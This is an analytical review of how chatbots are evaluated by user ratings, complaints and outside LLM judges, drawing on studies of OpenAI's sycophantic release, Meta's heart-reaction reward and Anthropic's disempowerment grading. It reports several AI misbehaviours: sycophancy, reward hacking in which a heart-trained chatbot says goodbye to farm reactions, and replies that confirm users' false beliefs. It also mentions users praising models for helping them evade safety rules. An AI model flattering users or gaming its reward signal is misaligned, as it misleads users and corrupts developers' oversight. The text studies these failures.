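| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test prompts | Generally good |
| Live test | A small number of users, through thumbs, choices between replies and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing | OpenAI's own experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

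The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

The case supports judging a chatbot by an independent standard, but it gives little evidence about whether the judge should stay out of the conversation. The expert testers were participants too, since they spent their time talking to the model. They differed from ordinary users in that they knew OpenAI's written standard for the model's behaviour and were paid to be critical. Even so, none of them explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The offline evaluations were done from outside the conversation, but they missed the problem because none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. User feedback also helped after the release, as one of the signals OpenAI monitored during the two days before it decided to act.

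OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some models early. It kept users as raters but said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction, like the delayed ratings in the shopping experiments, should catch bad advice but not changes in what the user wants.

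### Rewarding heart reactions

In describing Meta's experiment with the "Love" reaction, a heart, Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators follow rules written by researchers and may not want what the public wants. They chose the heart partly because it predicted which new users would return. When the share of a newcomer's first-day messages that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent higher for thumbs-up. These are associations, and people who already like a chatbot will probably both react to it and come back.

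The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and a label showing whether the user had added a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10 percent. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, with different weights on the heart reward, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

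| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in users' heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score, learned from annotators | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Rule-breaking replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often add one as they leave. The chatbots trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight said goodbye in response to every one of a series of nonsense messages.

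The goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts, though. Users sent about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to the original version and 128 to the version with the highest weight. The number of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2,080 per 100,000. If each of those extra replies was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would account for only about two of the 28 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. It is harder for a developer to judge when cheerfulness is excessive than to count goodbyes. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

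Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score, a third-party measure of the same three versions, fell by 16 percent at the highest weight, but the percentage means little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. If the scores follow the usual preference formula, the gap of 0.25 points means annotators would choose the original version's reply about 56 percent of the time. The comparison also favours the original version, since its training had no heart reward competing with helpfulness. Annotators and users therefore disagreed about which version was better, but the annotators' preference was mild.

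The researchers assigned users at random, so the heart reward clearly caused the extra hearts. It is less clear that users were more satisfied, since a warm farewell may prompt people to react even if they are no more satisfied. Hearts are also a weak measure of accuracy, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

### How users rated conversations that an outside reader flagged

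Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, compared users' ratings with an outside reading of the same conversations. They had Claude models read logs from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and look for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

- Reality distortion, for example when the chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is watching them.
- Value judgement distortion, for example when a user lets the chatbot decide whether their partner is a bad person.
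- Action distortion, for example when a user sends a partner messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. For conversations with at least moderate potential, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had drafted.

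Severe reality distortion, the most common of the severe forms, appeared in 0.076 percent (about one in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind.

Opus's grades were within one level of a human reader's more than 95 percent of the time. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one, and the comparison with users' ratings depends on that boundary. Opus is also a Claude model judging Claude's conversations, so it may share some of the chatbot's blind spots.

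For that comparison, the researchers applied the same grading to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 percent of them a thumbs-up.

| What the outside reader found | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
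| Signs that the user had made a moral judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

Users who had adopted a false belief still tended to approve of the conversation, as Bob did after he was converted, but those who had sent a message the chatbot wrote and disliked the result were much less likely to approve.

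However, part of this pattern comes from how Opus identified the cases. It recognised harmful actions largely from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. But many of the signs of a false belief were expressions of gratitude, such as users telling the chatbot it had opened their eyes. Users who regretted an action but never returned to the conversation don't appear in either group.

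The finding about potential harm doesn't have this problem. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But it is still only an association, because they could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which randomly assigned flattering and critical replies, make a real preference more plausible.

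The researchers also checked whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies shared the users' apparent preference for disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and let the reward model choose the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen hardly changed as the samples grew. The reward model was less biased than the thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't meaningfully reduce disempowering replies either.

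One of their examples raises doubts about the outside standard. A user with a report due has not eaten, can't concentrate, and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In one reply, the chatbot tells the user to stop and eat, take ten minutes off and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it gives nearly the same advice but asks what sounds more doable. The grading model classed the first reply as disempowering, while the reward model scored it much higher than the second (0.84 against −0.14). Many people would also prefer the first reply, since the user was too tired to choose and the decision was trivial. An annotator who strictly applies a rule about autonomy could penalise the help that the user needed.

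### Failures that users never mention

Unlike the users in these comparisons, most users leave no rating, and an outside reader may be the only one who notices that their conversation went wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for such cases in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published.

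Three language models tagged each conversation with signals such as "the user expresses frustration" or "the AI acknowledges a correction". Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those tags, without the conversation, and judged whether the chatbot had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing. It found failures in 63 percent of the conversations. Users gave a clear sign of trouble in 12 percent of these failures, mixed signs in 9 percent, and no sign in the other 79 percent.

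Three types of invisible failure were the most common. In a "walkaway", the user simply stops. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. In a "confidence trap", it states something false with confidence and the user accepts it. Confidence traps show most clearly why an outside reader can help, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

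The 79 percent figure probably overstates how often users miss a failure. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log could not include a complaint about the reply. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50 percent. Walkaways are especially hard to judge. The labelling models' definition, given in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), includes an unresolved goal, no further message and no natural ending. But people who got what they wanted also tend to leave without saying so, and the log can't show whether the user's goal was met unless the user stated it fully.

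Nobody asked the users whether these conversations had failed. The main check was how often Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether, and how visibly, the chatbot had failed. Their kappa was 0.62 when both models read the conversations and 0.84 when both read the reports of tags instead. Potts and Sudhof chose the second method because of this higher agreement, but two models that read the same report will agree more often even if the report is wrong.

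The researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent for each of the newer models, and most failures were still invisible. Some of that drop may reflect the judge's limits, because Opus 4.6 was now grading models about as capable as itself, and in one case its own answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model is worse at judging answers to problems it can't solve. Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 87.7 percent of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2 percent when it needed a user's feedback. If a strong chatbot makes a subtle mistake, both the user and an equally strong judge may miss it.

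### Complaints as a training signal

Some users react within the conversation, by rephrasing a request or pointing out an error. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS. Many people in the LMSYS collection were testing chatbots rather than using them. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback on the previous reply. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

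Button ratings, by contrast, are mostly positive. About 80 percent were positive in Anthropic's data, as were 77 percent of those from Trendyol's shoppers. The products differ, but people also use buttons and chat messages differently. A complaint in the chat can get the user a better answer, while a thumbs-down usually gets them nothing. A developer who trains on only one of these kinds of feedback will get a distorted picture of how satisfied people are.

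Praise in the chat is also a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS they were also the worst written, and many came from users who praised the model for helping them get around its safety rules. Rewarding praised replies would teach a chatbot to help other users do the same.

Liu, Zhang and Choi then tried training on the feedback. Rewarding praised replies and penalising criticised ones gave mixed results, and made one of the two models worse on WildBench, a test of difficult questions. They also had a stronger model rewrite each criticised reply using the content of the complaint, and compared this with having it answer the original question afresh. Training on the rewritten replies gave better scores in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but worse in all four on WildBench.

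Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy. They attribute that conclusion to LLM judges' tendency, noted earlier, to pass over fixes that depended on the feedback. In real chats, a stronger model fixed 70 percent of problems without seeing the complaint and 89 percent with it, while a weaker model fixed 26 percent without it and 53 percent with it. When only the response written with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred that response just 34 percent of the time for the stronger model and 54 percent for the weaker one.

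However, the researchers' measure of success favours their side. They asked another judge whether each reply addressed the user's complaint, and a reply written with the complaint in view is likely to do better on that test. When people checked these verdicts on real chats, their agreement with the judge was weak (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much stronger (0.81) in a separate experiment, where the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answer. There, too, the judge chose the stronger model's corrected version in only 54.6 percent of the cases where that version alone was right. LLM judges therefore clearly overlook some real improvements, but it is still uncertain how much users' everyday complaints would improve training.

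Many complaints are also personal. A language model used to sort the real feedback classified only 47.9 percent of it as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest depended on the individual user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan. Outside annotators can't anticipate such complaints, and training on them could teach the chatbot to apply one user's preferences to everyone else.

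### Who chooses to rate

The comparisons that use ratings depend on the few people who submit them. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who rate Claude are self-selected and probably rate more often after an unusually good or bad conversation.

The average rating can therefore be far from the average opinion. If satisfied users were twice as likely as dissatisfied users to press a button, a thumbs-up rate of 79.8 percent would mean that only about 66 percent of all users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to press one, the same rate would mean that about 89 percent were satisfied. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

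The same problem affects comparisons between groups of conversations. Users who are attached to a chatbot may be more eager to press thumbs-up when it pleases them, so the conversations flagged in Anthropic's study could get higher ratings than others even if their users were no more satisfied. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, and the share of rated conversations with signs of disempowerment also rose. The chatbot may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Fewer people may also have bothered to report simple failures as the models improved, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the ratings.

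*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw the chatbot. It also included a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. In both the platform data and the trial, very heavy users reported more signs of dependence on it. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues.

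Unlike a thumbs-up on one reply, a survey answer can cover months of use, and surveys include people who may never rate anything. But survey respondents are also self-selected, and dependent users may not recognise that they are dependent. Because emotional use is concentrated in a few people, harm to them could be as hard to see in a chatbot's average rating as harm to gameable users.
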